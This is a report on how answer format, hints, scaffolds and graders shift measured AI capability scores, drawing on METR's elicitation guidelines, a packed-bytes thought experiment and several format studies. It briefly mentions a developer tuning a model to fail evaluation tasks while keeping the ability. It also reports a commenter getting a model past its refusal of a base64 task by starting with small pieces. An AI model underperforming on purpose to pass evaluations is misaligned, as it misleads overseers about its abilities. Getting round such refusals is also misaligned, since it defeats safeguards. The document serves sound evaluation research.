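# How output format and hints change the measured capability of AI models

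## How a capability score is produced

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, checks its output, and reports how many tasks it solved. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many evaluators share. Ghosh (2026) notes in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* that scores influence which systems people build, adopt and trust. Most readers treat scores like exam results, taking 90% on a mathematics test to mean that the model can do mathematics and 0% to mean that it can't.

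That reading fails when the score depends on the form of the answer. The same model can score near the maximum on a problem when it answers in ordinary text and zero on the same problem when it must give the answer in another form, such as bits packed into bytes. Milder cases occur in ordinary benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model scoring 90% on a bias benchmark can score 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options; neither number is obviously the model's real score.

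This is a practical problem because developers and governments use such scores to judge whether a model is dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry out cyberattacks in simulated networks, and developers commission similar tests from outside organisations. If a model scores zero on such a test only because of the required file format, the result is falsely reassuring, and the first person to ask for the answer in an easier form will find the ability the test missed. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) classes an avoidable failure to draw out a capability as "a measurement failure", meaning that the score doesn't measure what the evaluator claims.

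### From task to score

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, recently built a small evaluation that shows the whole process of producing a score. A post on a Korean developer forum, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes it. The task is a materials science problem about graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Graphene scatters laser light in a pattern with a few peaks, called its Raman spectrum, and the ratio between two of the peaks indicates how many defects the sheet has. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, has to fit curves to the peaks and write its numbers to a result file.

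The evaluator begins with the task text, which defines the problem and the conditions for success. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, suggests that two experts in the field should independently reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. Small omissions in the text can make a task fall short of this standard. In an example Anthropic gives from an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the tests look in one particular location. A competent agent can then fail because it saved the script somewhere else.

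The prompt is everything the model reads at the start, including the task text. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) distinguish instructions that belong to the benchmark, such as a required output format, from those that come from the evaluator's own software, such as worked examples or advice on recovering from errors. The evaluator also decides how much to tell the model about the problem, which can matter a great deal. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Akata (2026) varied five parts of an agent's setup on four scientific tasks and found that the information given to the agent had a larger effect than either its time limit or the size of the model.

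The evaluator chooses a version of the model and a setting for how long it reasons. A higher setting doesn't reliably improve accuracy. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, in which more reasoning effort lowered accuracy more often than not. The score can also depend on how the evaluator accesses the model. Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider's content filter may block a request before the model generates anything, and an evaluator who looks only at answers will record this as a failed task.

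The scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around the model that runs its tools, manages its memory and controls when it stops. Rogge (2026), in *Evaluating agents on the Hub*, describes current benchmark tasks that take tens or hundreds of tool calls. The scaffold passes the result of each call back to the model and can lose part of it. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examines a scaffold that cut off tool results at 6,000 characters. Over 720 runs, it shortened 3,827 of 11,189 results. One field in those shortened results reached the model in only 4.7% of 742 calls, while another field in the same results got through 99.3% of the time. A model can't use a value it never receives, however well it reasons. The evaluator also sets a budget at this stage, in time, attempts or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

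The model must then produce an output that can be scored, and a run can fail at this step even if the model could do the task. In its graphene evaluation, Hugging Face ran gpt-oss-120b three times on each of eight synthetic spectra, and 13 of the 24 runs failed. Eleven of those failures had no result file, and only two had a bad fit. The model's score would be 11 out of 24, or about 46%, but it might have been able to fit the peaks in anywhere from 11 to 22 runs, because a missing file is no evidence about the fit. Hugging Face had to use the traces, the step-by-step records of each run, to distinguish the two kinds of failure, because the score counts them the same.

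A grader, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides whether the output counts as correct. The strictest common rule is exact match, which accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference answer. Often a program must first extract the answer from a longer reply, using a method the evaluator chooses. The documentation of lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used package for running benchmarks, includes a sample pattern that captures the word after "The answer is". This pattern captures nothing from the reply "It's Paris", and it captures only the 3 from "The answer is 3.14" because it stops at the decimal point.

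Graders can also be too generous. For the graphene task, a script that read off the peak heights without any fitting produced the expected defect ratio on all eight spectra. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so Hugging Face added a check on the fitted values for each peak. Both kinds of mistake seem common. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) cites audits that found brittle or incomplete graders across widely used agent benchmarks.

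Last, the evaluator combines many verdicts into one number. Evaluators repeat tasks because models behave differently from run to run, and they must then choose how to summarize the results. An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding every time, so an evaluator could honestly report 98%, 75% or 42%. In Akata's experiments, differences between runs of the same setup accounted for about 54% of the variance in outcomes, and changes to the setup accounted for the rest.

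### What a leaderboard leaves out

For a given set of tasks, the chain can be written compactly:

S(model, scaffold, prompt, format, budget, grader)

Here S is the average score over repeated runs, and the six arguments make up the configuration. Format is the form the model's answer must take. It is a separate argument, even though the prompt usually describes it, because an evaluator can change the format and leave everything else the same. The puzzle about text and packed bytes then compares the values of S for two configurations that differ in the fourth argument.

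Inspect, the evaluation framework from UK AISI, builds a test from separate parts, including a dataset, a solver that produces the output and a scorer that grades it. Its guide implements a benchmark of short factual questions in a few lines of code, with a second model as the grader. Replacing that grader with exact match would take a small edit and could well change the score, even though the model being tested is the same.

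A leaderboard usually prints only the first argument. Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, observes that public rankings of coding agents typically list a model name and a pass rate and say too little about the scaffold. Zhu and colleagues show what this costs with a simple example. Two models score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. If both ran under one configuration, then

S(A, s, p, f, b, g) − S(B, s, p, f, b, g) = 4

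and the four points are a fair comparison of A with B under those particular conditions. They are no guarantee about other conditions. Zhu and colleagues compare this to testing wings in a wind tunnel, where engineers can trust the comparison because the airflow was the same, and where the measurement still applies only to that airflow. If each developer instead tuned its own scaffold, the four points compare two complete systems, and nobody can tell from the scores how much the models contributed.

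Akata's results suggest that the effects of format and scaffold depend on the model and the rest of the setup. Extra time, for example, helped only when the agent had enough information, or a capable enough model, to use it. A penalty measured for one model under one setup may therefore be the wrong correction for another.

### Capability and elicitation

Capability means what a system can do under some tested or achievable setup, not just what it did in one test. It is closer to the highest value of S that anyone could reach for a model than to any single value. Evaluators looking for that maximum may vary the scaffold, prompt, format and budget. They should not vary the grader, which only needs to be correct, because a more lenient grader raises the score without the model doing anything better.

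Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, scaffolds, compute or further training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a given setup and its score in the best setup known:

gap = S(best known setup) − S(given setup)

A measured gap is a minimum, because somebody may later find a better setup than the best one known. Anthropic reports a large gap for its model Claude Opus 4.5, which first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, and later scored 95%. Only part of that 53-point difference is elicitation in the strict sense, because Anthropic repaired faulty tasks and grading as well as loosening the scaffold.

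A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation, like any other fact about scores, depends on the test's configuration. The same problems may be saturated when models answer in text but produce scores of zero in a format the models handle badly. A test on which every model scores zero also fails to distinguish between them.

### Why evaluators try to draw out the best performance

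In March 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published guidelines that made an early and unusually explicit case for elicitation. METR wanted a test score to represent what a model could do after a plausible amount of further improvement, rather than what it did as supplied. One reason was that somebody might modify the model, for instance after stealing it or after its developer published it. Another was that, even if nobody could modify it, many users of a widely deployed model would try many prompts and tools, and evaluators can't easily set an upper limit on what those users will find. METR also worried that a developer could tune a model to fail the specific tasks in a test while keeping most of the underlying ability, which active elicitation makes harder.

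The procedure starts by giving the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, plus the best scaffold available. The evaluator then reads and sorts the model's failures on a set of practice tasks. A failure is "spurious" if it has nothing to do with ability and has an easy, general fix. The evaluator should correct for spurious failures even in the final test, either by fixing the problem and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success. A failure with no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, is "real". The evaluator tries to overcome real failures on the practice tasks but lets them stand in the final test. METR calls the cases in between "tradeoffs". For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but telling it to hurry could hurt its performance on other tasks.

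METR classifies many of the failures that occur between task and score as spurious, including failure to follow simple formatting, incorrect automatic scoring and ambiguous instructions. A failure caused by missing knowledge is also spurious if the evaluator could put the missing fact, such as the date or how the tools work, in every prompt. It is real if the model lacked a hint that only one task needs. A sentence explaining an unusual file format fits neither description well, because only one task needs it but it reveals nothing about the solution.

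METR (2024) also tried to measure how much elicitation improves performance, using 195 agent tasks. OpenAI's training after pretraining raised GPT-4's score from 5% to 30% with the same simple scaffold. METR's better tools, prompts and selection of actions then raised it to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. METR tentatively concluded that large further gains are hard to get once a developer has trained a model competently as an agent. However, two open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these effect sizes are mainly of historical interest.

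METR called the guidelines "reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation using them or tested whether its categories of failure are valid. In the overview of its evaluation resources, METR also acknowledges the opposite risk, that an evaluator who wrongly treats failures as spurious will overestimate the model. This risk seems greatest when the evaluator can count a failed run as a success. If the result file is missing, an evaluator who assumes that only the last step went wrong may credit the model with a fit it never made.

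## Switching the output from ASCII text to packed bytes

A search of papers, web pages and news found no published source for the packed-bytes result, in which an agent does well with text but scores zero with packed bytes until it gets a hint. The task, the models, the number of runs and the size of the effect are therefore unknown. The mechanism is still worth examining, because the bytes are easy to write out by hand and other experiments have measured parts of the problem.

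Even the word "output" is ambiguous without the source. It could mean what the agent submits, or data from another program that the agent has to recover, as in reverse engineering. Only the first is a change of output format, the fourth argument of S, and the example below uses that meaning. Evidence about reading bytes is still useful, because an agent has to read a packed file back to check it.

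### The same bits in two forms

Take the bits 10110010. ASCII text uses one byte for each digit, with 31 in hexadecimal for a 1 and 30 for a 0, so the answer takes eight bytes:

31 30 31 31 30 30 31 30

The ASCII file contains the text 10110010. These eight bits fit in a single byte, but the byte's value depends on the order in which the agent packs them. The value is 128 + 32 + 16 + 2 = 178, or B2 in hexadecimal, if the first bit is the most significant, and 1 + 4 + 8 + 64 = 77, or 4D, if it is the least significant.

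The twelve bits 101100101110 fill one and a half bytes, so the agent has to add four bits of padding. It will probably put zeros at the end, but it could instead treat the string as the binary number 2,862 and write that in two bytes, which puts the zeros at the front.

| How the agent packs 101100101110 | Bytes in the file |
| --- | --- |
| First bit most significant, zeros at the end | B2 E0 |
| First bit least significant, zeros at the end | 4D 07 |
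| As one number, high byte first | 0B 2E |
| As one number, low byte first | 2E 0B |

All four files are reasonable answers to "submit the bits as packed bytes", but a grader that compares files will accept only one of them. A reader also needs to know how many bits were packed, since B2 E0 could equally represent sixteen bits ending in five zeros.

The agent can't type B2 in its reply either. Models reply in text, and almost all software stores text as UTF-8, which reserves the byte values from 80 to BF for the later bytes of a longer character, so B2 alone is invalid. Typing the character whose number is B2, a superscript 2, doesn't help, because UTF-8 stores it as the two bytes C2 B2. Under the other bit order the answer would be 4D, the letter M, which a text reply could carry. In general the agent has to write the file through code, where it can make new mistakes. Writing the superscript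 character in text mode will usually produce C2 B2, and a command that prints to a file may add a newline, the byte 0A. Graders of text often ignore a final newline, but in a packed file it adds eight bits.

An evaluator can avoid most of this by accepting a readable stand-in, such as the two characters "B2", and converting it before grading.

### Extra encoding work

A packed score may be lower because the agent finds the right bits but makes a mistake turning them into bytes. *Base64Bench*, a small benchmark from October 2025, measured a similar conversion without tools. Base64 represents arbitrary bytes with 64 ordinary characters. The encoder takes three bytes, splits their 24 bits into four groups of six, and writes one character per group. The byte B2 becomes "sg==", where the equals signs are padding. Like packing, this regroups bits, but it is slightly more awkward because the groups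 straddle byte boundaries.

The benchmark has 1,700 strings of 34 types, from common words to simulated private keys. Each model had to encode and decode every string, for 3,400 samples in total, and could output only the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% exactly right, Claude Sonnet 4 got 73.7%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning got 65.8%. Many misses were close, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rises to 91.6% if an answer needs to be only 95% similar to the target.

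Long random strings were much harder than words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet encoded strings of about 130 random characters perfectly 42% of the time and decoded them 58% of the time. No model encoded a simulated private key of about 1,700 characters. Success on the shorter random strings suggests that the models had learned some of the procedure, since they can't have memorised the answers.

*Base64Bench* also had an elicitation problem. It leaves out Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, probably among the strongest candidates, because they refused the task or content filters blocked too many of their outputs. In the comments, a reader reports getting Sonnet 4.5 to decode a long passage by starting with very small pieces and working up.

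Newer models have superseded all of these, and a search found no later *Base64Bench* scores. The nearest recent evidence comes from a harder task. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, gave six models a small executable (a file of machine code that a computer runs), written out as about 1,500 groups of eight binary digits. Each model had one attempt, without tools, to change the program's behaviour by replacing some of the bits. Hidden tests then ran the edited file. In half the runs, the prompt also contained a disassembler listing, which shows the same bytes as readable instructions.

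| Model | Solved with bits only (of 500) | Solved with listing (of 500) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 | 498 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 | 490 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 190 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 112 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 | 142 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 | 90 |

A more readable form of the same information raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score from 48% to 98% but made little difference for Claude Opus 5.5. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, 2026) found a similar split among nine models that reverse engineered two programs. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, improved substantially with a richer representation of the code, while frontier models showed no significant change. Awkward representations seem to hurt stronger models less, at least when the models have to read them.

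Even the weaker models in Chacón Sartori's experiment could convert short pieces of text to and from binary. Given only the bits, gpt-oss-120b solved 63 of 75 runs on tasks where the compiler's version of the change affects only data, such as replacing the message "door shut" with "door ajar". On tasks that change instructions, it solved 26 of 425. So it could often find letters among binary digits and write new ones, and its trouble was mostly with machine code. Packing a known string of bits into bytes is more like converting text than writing machine code.

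Conversion can also fail because it takes too many tokens. In one task, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needed 49,516 tokens to find the answer from the bits and 3,730 with the listing. Across all tasks, it hit the output limit before giving an answer in 254 of its 500 bits-only runs. These failures, like the missing result files in the graphene evaluation, are not evidence that the model converted the bits wrongly.

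Length is probably the main remaining difficulty for a model that types out its answer. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested whether models can reproduce long sequences of two symbols exactly. In its main test, each symbol was a single token, which ruled out failures caused only by a vocabulary that merges several digits into one token.

An agent with a command line doesn't have to type the bytes itself, because the packbits function in NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, does the conversion in one call. Extra encoding work therefore seems the least likely of the candidate causes when a current agent that can run code falls to zero. It is a much better explanation for a model that has no tools and must produce thousands of bits.

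### An unstated convention

The agent may instead pack the right bits correctly by a different convention from the grader's. Suppose it finds the right bits in a share s of its runs and, when it does, picks the grader's convention with probability q. If nothing else goes wrong,

S(packed) = q × s

An agent that chose between the two bit orders at random would keep about half of its text score. With s = 1, its chance of failing ten independent runs in a row would be 1 in 1,024. A score of exactly zero over many runs therefore requires q to be close to zero.

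That is quite plausible, because models tend to write the same familiar code each time, and packbits treats the first bit as the most significant unless the caller asks for the opposite. If the reference file uses the opposite order, an agent that relies on the default will fail every run, and one sentence in the prompt could fix all of them. Of the candidate causes, a bit-order mismatch most easily produces an all-or-nothing result.

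Graders sometimes enforce rules that the model was never given. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested how well models use tools in Polish after their weights were compressed to between eight and two bits each. An audit found that some task files banned tool calls, and that the grader enforced the ban although the test software never passed it to the model. The study kept its original runs and reran the affected tasks with the ban in the prompt. It also ran a control with the old prompt, which reproduced the original outputs, token counts and verdicts, so any change in the results could be attributed to the added rule.

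In the same study, some models made the required calls and reached the right number but returned it in the wrong data type. A rounding problem also affected 14 of the 96 recorded arithmetic failures. Before this was corrected, performance seemed to collapse between four-bit and three-bit weights, but in the corrected data the collapse came one step lower. A small grading fault had changed a conclusion about the models, which is worse than lowering every model's score by a few points.

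Stating the convention doesn't always solve the problem. Chacón Sartori's prompt specified that the files were little endian, meaning that each four-byte instruction is stored with its least significant byte first. The disassembler listing shows the bytes in the opposite order. Models used the listing's order in their edits 228 times when they had the listing, but only 14 times without it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 never made this mistake. The listing helped the weaker models overall, but it also gave them a second byte order to confuse with the first.

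Chacón Sartori then reversed the bytes in all 242 of these edits and graded them again. Only 65 passed, and the other 177 failed even in the right byte order, so finding a convention error in a failed run doesn't show that the rest of the answer was right. Chacón Sartori also accepted answers in hexadecimal as well as in bits, because "rejecting them would score the format instead of the edit".

### The loss of a self-check

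Text may also help the agent catch mistakes before the final step. Suppose the task is to recover a small black-and-white picture with one bit per pixel. An agent that prints its answer as rows of digits can see whether a shape appears, and keep working if it doesn't. The packed file prints as a few unreadable symbols, so the agent has to think of unpacking it to check. If it doesn't, it may submit a wrong answer that it would have caught in text.

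This cause should matter only when a right answer looks different from a wrong one. If the correct bits look random, printing them as text confirms little beyond how many there are. A reply in the comments on *Base64Bench* suggests that Sonnet 4.5 may have made sense of a passage of damaged base64 by comparing it with words it knew, and that a long encryption key has no such words. The comparison can also mislead the model. In that passage, it turned a corrupted form of "CTENIDAE", a name from the original text, into "CANDIDATE".

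A self-check can't show whether an agent has followed an unstated packing convention. An agent that packs 101100101110 as 4D 07 and unpacks the file by the same rule gets the original bits back, but a grader whose reference is B2 E0 still rejects the file.

No one has directly measured how much readable output helps an agent, but *SWE-Test* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much feedback helps in general. Its agents look for software vulnerabilities by predicting inputs, either with or without feedback. GLM-5.1 ran 60 trials in each mode at low, medium and high reasoning effort. It passed 25.0%, 28.3% and 38.3% of them with feedback, and 6.7%, 3.3% and 18.3% without. Across all three settings, it passed 55 of 180 trials with feedback and 17 of 180 without.

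That effect is large, but probably only part of it comes from the agent confirming a finished answer. Feedback roughly halved what *SWE-Test* classes as navigation failures, from 76 to 37 across the three settings, and barely changed the number of other failures, so it seems to have helped agents find their way through the problem. A readable intermediate result might help as much, or much less. The comparison is suggestive at best, because text output gives an agent something to inspect but no outside information.

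### An experiment that separates the causes

An evaluator can't distinguish these explanations by comparing one text score with one packed score, because the score would drop under all of them. The evaluator needs to vary the format and the stated convention separately, and to add two arms that remove particular difficulties. The model, tasks, tools and budget should stay the same.

| Arm | What the agent submits | Convention in the prompt | Addition |
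| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text, unstated | Text | No | None |
| Text, stated | Text | Yes | None |
| Packed, unstated | Packed bytes | No | None |
| Packed, stated | Packed bytes | Yes | None |
| Evaluator packs | Text | Yes | The evaluator's program packs the text before grading |
| Packed with checker | Packed bytes | Yes | The agent can run a checker on its file |

In the text arms the stated convention would be something like "only the digits 0 and 1, in order, with no spaces". It is there because any extra sentence about the answer might make an agent more careful. The effect of the packing convention is then the gain from stating it in the packed arms, minus the gain from stating one in the text arms:

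[S(packed, stated) − S(packed, unstated)] − [S(text, stated) − S(text, unstated)]

*CrackMeBench* (2026), a reverse-engineering benchmark, tells agents to validate their answers locally where possible and allows at most three submissions to the external program that judges them. This cap limits guessing, but the twelve-bit example has only four likely packings, so an agent with three submissions could often find the convention by trial and error. A better checker for this experiment would unpack the agent's file by the stated convention and print the bits without judging whether they are correct, which would restore little more than the readability that packing removed.

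If a single cause explains the whole drop, the arms should score as follows, with both plain text arms scoring high in every case.

| Cause | Packed, unstated | Packed, stated | Evaluator packs | Packed with checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unstated convention | Low | High | High | High |
| Extra encoding work | Low | Low | High | Low, or partly recovered |
| Loss of self-check | Low | Low | High | High |

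If output packed by the evaluator scores lower than the text output, the evaluator's packing program or reference file has an error, and the packed scores are invalid until someone fixes it.

More than one cause may be at work, in which case the loss that remains after the prompt states the convention splits into two parts:

S(evaluator packs) − S(packed, stated) = [S(evaluator packs) − S(checker)] + [S(checker) − S(packed, stated)]

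The first bracket is mostly encoding work and the second is mostly the missing self-check. The two overlap, because an agent that sees its unpacked bits can also notice and repair a conversion error, which moves some encoding trouble into the second bracket. The order of the repairs also matters. If agents regularly make conversion errors, stating the convention before fixing those errors may change nothing, even though the convention was also missing.

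Traces can resolve some of this. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) gives an example from a test in which agents ran a simulator and answered a question from its report. Some agents received the report directly in their context, and others had to open it through a table of contents. For every run, the study recorded whether the agent's simulation produced the correct value and whether the agent then answered with it. The simulator always gives the same result for the same input, so rerunning each agent's input showed whether its simulation had produced the correct value.

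Agents produced the correct value about as often under both arrangements, but they gave it as their answer less often with the table of contents. Adding an instruction that named the report as the authoritative source did not change how often agents produced a correct value, but it raised to 99% the share of those agents who then used it.

The evaluator can search each trace for the correct bit string and then inspect the submitted file. If the correct bits appear and the file matches another packing, such as 4D 07 instead of B2 E0, the agent used a different convention. If the correct bits appear but the file matches no known packing, the conversion probably went wrong. If the correct bits never appear, the agent didn't solve the problem in that run, and the evaluator should check whether it stopped at a point where readable output would have shown an error. This analysis needs no additional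 runs, but it will miss an agent that writes the bytes without printing the bits first.

Test answers should be several bytes long, because a single byte may not reveal the bit order. Of the 256 possible bytes, 16 read the same in both directions, such as 10011001. The number of bits in an answer also shouldn't be a multiple of eight. Half of the tasks could have answers with a visible pattern and half could have random-looking ones. A missing self-check should lower scores mainly on the patterned answers, while a wrong convention should lower them equally on both.

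The wording of a hint that restores a score also helps explain why the agent failed. "The first bit is the most significant" only specifies a convention, so if it restores the score, the original task text was probably incomplete. "Write the bits as text, check them, then convert the file" gives a method without specifying the bit order. If that hint restores the score, the agent could do the task but didn't check its work without prompting, and a clearer file specification would not have changed that.

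## How other output formats change accuracy

Several studies from 2026 gave models the same questions, or the same text, in different forms and measured what changed. The effects ranged from undetectable to 64 percentage points, and one very small model went from perfect scores to zero. Large format effects therefore occur outside the packed-bytes case, but the studies that found them used small or deliberately damaged models, or graded the two formats by different methods.

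### Choosing an answer and writing one

The most familiar format change is from multiple choice, where the model picks from a list, to free-form answers, where it writes its own. The largest reported difference comes from *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026). The paper studies whether a model can reuse a saved reading of a long text, but it also measures how much the evaluator's choices affect scores. Switching the answer format changed the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from 2024, by 64 points. Using the wrong chat template (the markers that show where each turn begins) lowered accuracy by only about 5 points.

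Lucky guesses can't explain most of this. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest from four options. Then

S(multiple choice) = k + (1 − k)/4

S(free-form) = k

and the gap, (1 − k)/4, is at most 25 points. Shepard gives only the size of the difference, without the two scores or the direction. Even if multiple choice did better, at least 39 of the 64 points must have another cause.

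The scoring method is an obvious possible cause of the 64-point gap. In the multiple-choice version, the model wrote nothing; Shepard scored each option by the probability the model assigned to it, averaged over the option's tokens, and counted the highest-scoring option as the model's answer. In the free-form version, the model had to write the answer itself, and an automatic scorer had to recognise it. A model may rank the right answer above three wrong ones without being able to produce it, and a scorer may miss a right answer in unexpected wording. The gap alone doesn't show how much each problem contributed. Shepard warns that validating a scorer on one answer format doesn't validate it for another.

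The format also changed one of Shepard's findings about the model. Wrong alternatives that closely resemble the right answer make questions harder, and Shepard tested whether they lower accuracy more when a question combines two facts than when it needs only one. With multiple choice, they lowered accuracy by 14 points more on two-fact questions, above the 10-point threshold Shepard had fixed in advance. With free-form answers, the difference was 5 points in the opposite direction, so an evaluator who used only that format would have reported no effect.

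*Safety Under Scaffolding* has a better comparison, with larger models. David Gringras gave five models from early 2026 the same 220 questions in both formats and under two setups, for 4,400 answers. He fixed the design before collecting the data but treats the experiment as exploratory.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
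| Sycophancy | The model doesn't just agree with the user | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | It avoids social stereotypes | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| AI factual recall | It knows facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU | It has academic knowledge | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Neither format is easier on every task. All five models scored 7 to 11 points higher on MMLU when given the options, which makes sense because one of the options is the right answer. On a sycophancy question, the options also include the answer that would please the user. Gringras suggests that seeing this answer may make the model more likely to choose it, but did not test this.

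Part of the MMLU difference comes from questions that depend on their answer options. Three of the 50 questions referred to the missing list of options. Without those three, the gap for models called directly falls from 8.8 to 6.0 points.

The effect of format on sycophancy scores varied widely between models. GPT-5.2 barely changed, from 57.1% with multiple choice to 60.0% without, while Claude Opus 4.6 rose 33 points, from 42.1% to 75.0%. As a result, GPT-5.2 ranked first of the five models with multiple choice, but Opus 4.6 ranked first without it. Opus 4.6 was among the strongest models of its time, so large format effects are not confined to weak models. But sycophancy is a tendency, and a model may be able to disagree with a user yet not do so. On MMLU, which is closer to a test of ability, no model's score changed by more than 11 points between formats.

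A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, while another model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences in the table also include any disagreement between the two grading methods. A correction to the study's results shows how much this can matter. In an earlier post, *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras reported a BBQ difference of 16.2 points, with 83.0% for multiple choice and 99.2% for open-ended answers. The main experiment then had 62,808 observations from six models. In the paper's October revision, the difference is 4.8 points. The open-ended score is the same in both, so only the multiple-choice score was corrected.

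The post also describes an error that Gringras caught before publication. A faulty pattern for extracting multiple-choice answers had produced a false 48-point gap on one benchmark, and the scores looked normal until Gringras compared them with the raw replies. A reported format effect of that size may be a bug, and reading a few dozen replies is an easy way to check.

Evaluators can also change the format without meaning to. Gringras began looking at answer formats only after finding that one scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split a question into parts.

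### Exact copies and strict templates

*The Brain That Goes Quiet* (Jo, 2026) reports an all-or-nothing effect like the one in the packed-bytes story. Jo built a question-answering system for a laptop with 8 GB of graphics memory. A large model writes the answers in advance, and a small one only has to repeat the stored answer to the user. The small model, MiniCPM5-1B, has about a billion parameters, compressed to four bits each. It repeated the answer exactly in nine of nine tries when the answer stood on a bare line after a marker, but in none of nine when the same answer was in quotation marks. It also failed all nine tries when the answer was a field in JSON, a common text format that labels each piece of data.

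Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, even with only nine tries. If the tries were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are 66% to 100% for the marker line and 0% to 34% for each of the other two. The sample is much weaker evidence about other answers, because Jo used the same content throughout. In a related test, the model copied a 232-token answer perfectly but failed on a 236-token answer that contained repeated text. It drifted into Chinese and paraphrase, and changed "VRAM slack" to "RAM slack", which refers to a different kind of memory. Even a more lenient grader would therefore have marked that answer wrong.

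Jo varied how the answer was presented to the model and left the required reply format unchanged. The result is still relevant because it shows that a weak enough model can fail at simple copying after a change in punctuation.

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, did vary the output. They took eight open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and damaged them step by step in seven ways, including random noise in the weights, the removal of whole layers, and three compression methods that developers use in practice. This makes it possible to watch a format effect grow as a model gets weaker. The models answered questions from 16 short tasks, such as adding numbers or naming capitals, in four formats:

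- Choose: the evaluator compares the probabilities of the candidate answers, and the model writes nothing.
- Answer: the model writes only the answer.
- JSON: the model writes the answer inside a fixed JSON template.
- Twice: the model writes the answer two times with a comma in between.

Because guessing helps in some formats more than in others, Wang and Bagci rescaled each score to the share of ability that the model has kept:

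c(d) = [a(d) − κ] / [a(0) − κ]

Here a(d) is accuracy at damage level d, a(0) is accuracy before any damage, and κ is the score from guessing. They then fitted a simple curve,

c(d) ≈ exp(−n × h(d))

where h(d) is the strength of the damage and n is the fragility of one task in one format. Under random damage, the median n was 1.5 times as large for Answer as for Choose, 2.5 times for JSON and about 8 times for Twice. Compression gave the same order with slightly smaller ratios.

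These ratios have a large effect on scores. If damage leaves a model with 90% of its ability in the Choose format, the fitted curve predicts that it keeps 85% (0.9^1.5) in the Answer format, 77% in JSON and only 43% in Twice. Across all the damaged models, the format affected how much ability survived about as much as the task did. The gap between Choose and Twice was 0.42 on the 0-to-1 scale. Wang and Bagci found a gap of 0.33 between the quarter of tasks in which the undamaged model most clearly preferred the right answer and the quarter in which it did so least. Ranking the tasks by how much ability survived gives a gap of 0.44, but choosing the extremes after the fact inflates that figure.

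Most of the extra fragility of JSON and Twice came from failures to follow the template. When Wang and Bagci counted any reply that contained the right answer, the ratios for Answer, JSON and Twice shrank to 1.45, 1.64 and 1.93. At intermediate damage, 83% of the errors in the Twice format broke the template, and 79% of those replies still contained the correct answer. When a model failed a question in Twice, it got the same question right in Answer 69% of the time, while the reverse happened in only 1% to 4% of cases. Calls to software functions, which agents rely on, failed in a similar way. In four of the models, 68% of the errors caused by damage were format failures, and 77% of those had the right function and arguments.

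So a weakened model loses the ability to produce an exact form before it loses the ability to find the answer. Why one form fails before another is less clear. Twice failed before JSON, even though the JSON template has more fixed symbols to get right than Twice's single comma. Wang and Bagci registered four explanations in advance, each based on how confident the undamaged model was in the output it had to write. Each explanation had to fit the measured fragility with a value of at least 0.65 and put the formats in the right order in enough of the models.

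| What the explanation measures in the undamaged model | Fit | Models with the right order | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The lead of the correct token over its strongest rival at the decisive positions | 0.459 | 3 of 7 (4 needed) | Failed |
| How far the format instruction raises the probability of the right output, combined with the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one | 0.671 | 4 of 6 (4 needed) | Partial success |
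| The lead of the right answer over the best wrong one, with both written out fully in the format | 0.540 | 2 of 8 (6 needed) | Failed |
| The same lead, measured only on the first copy of the answer | 0.583 | 0 of 8 (6 needed) | Failed |

Even the partly successful measure did not explain the difference between JSON and Twice. An evaluator therefore can't yet use a model's confidence to predict which output format will reduce accuracy, and has to test the formats.

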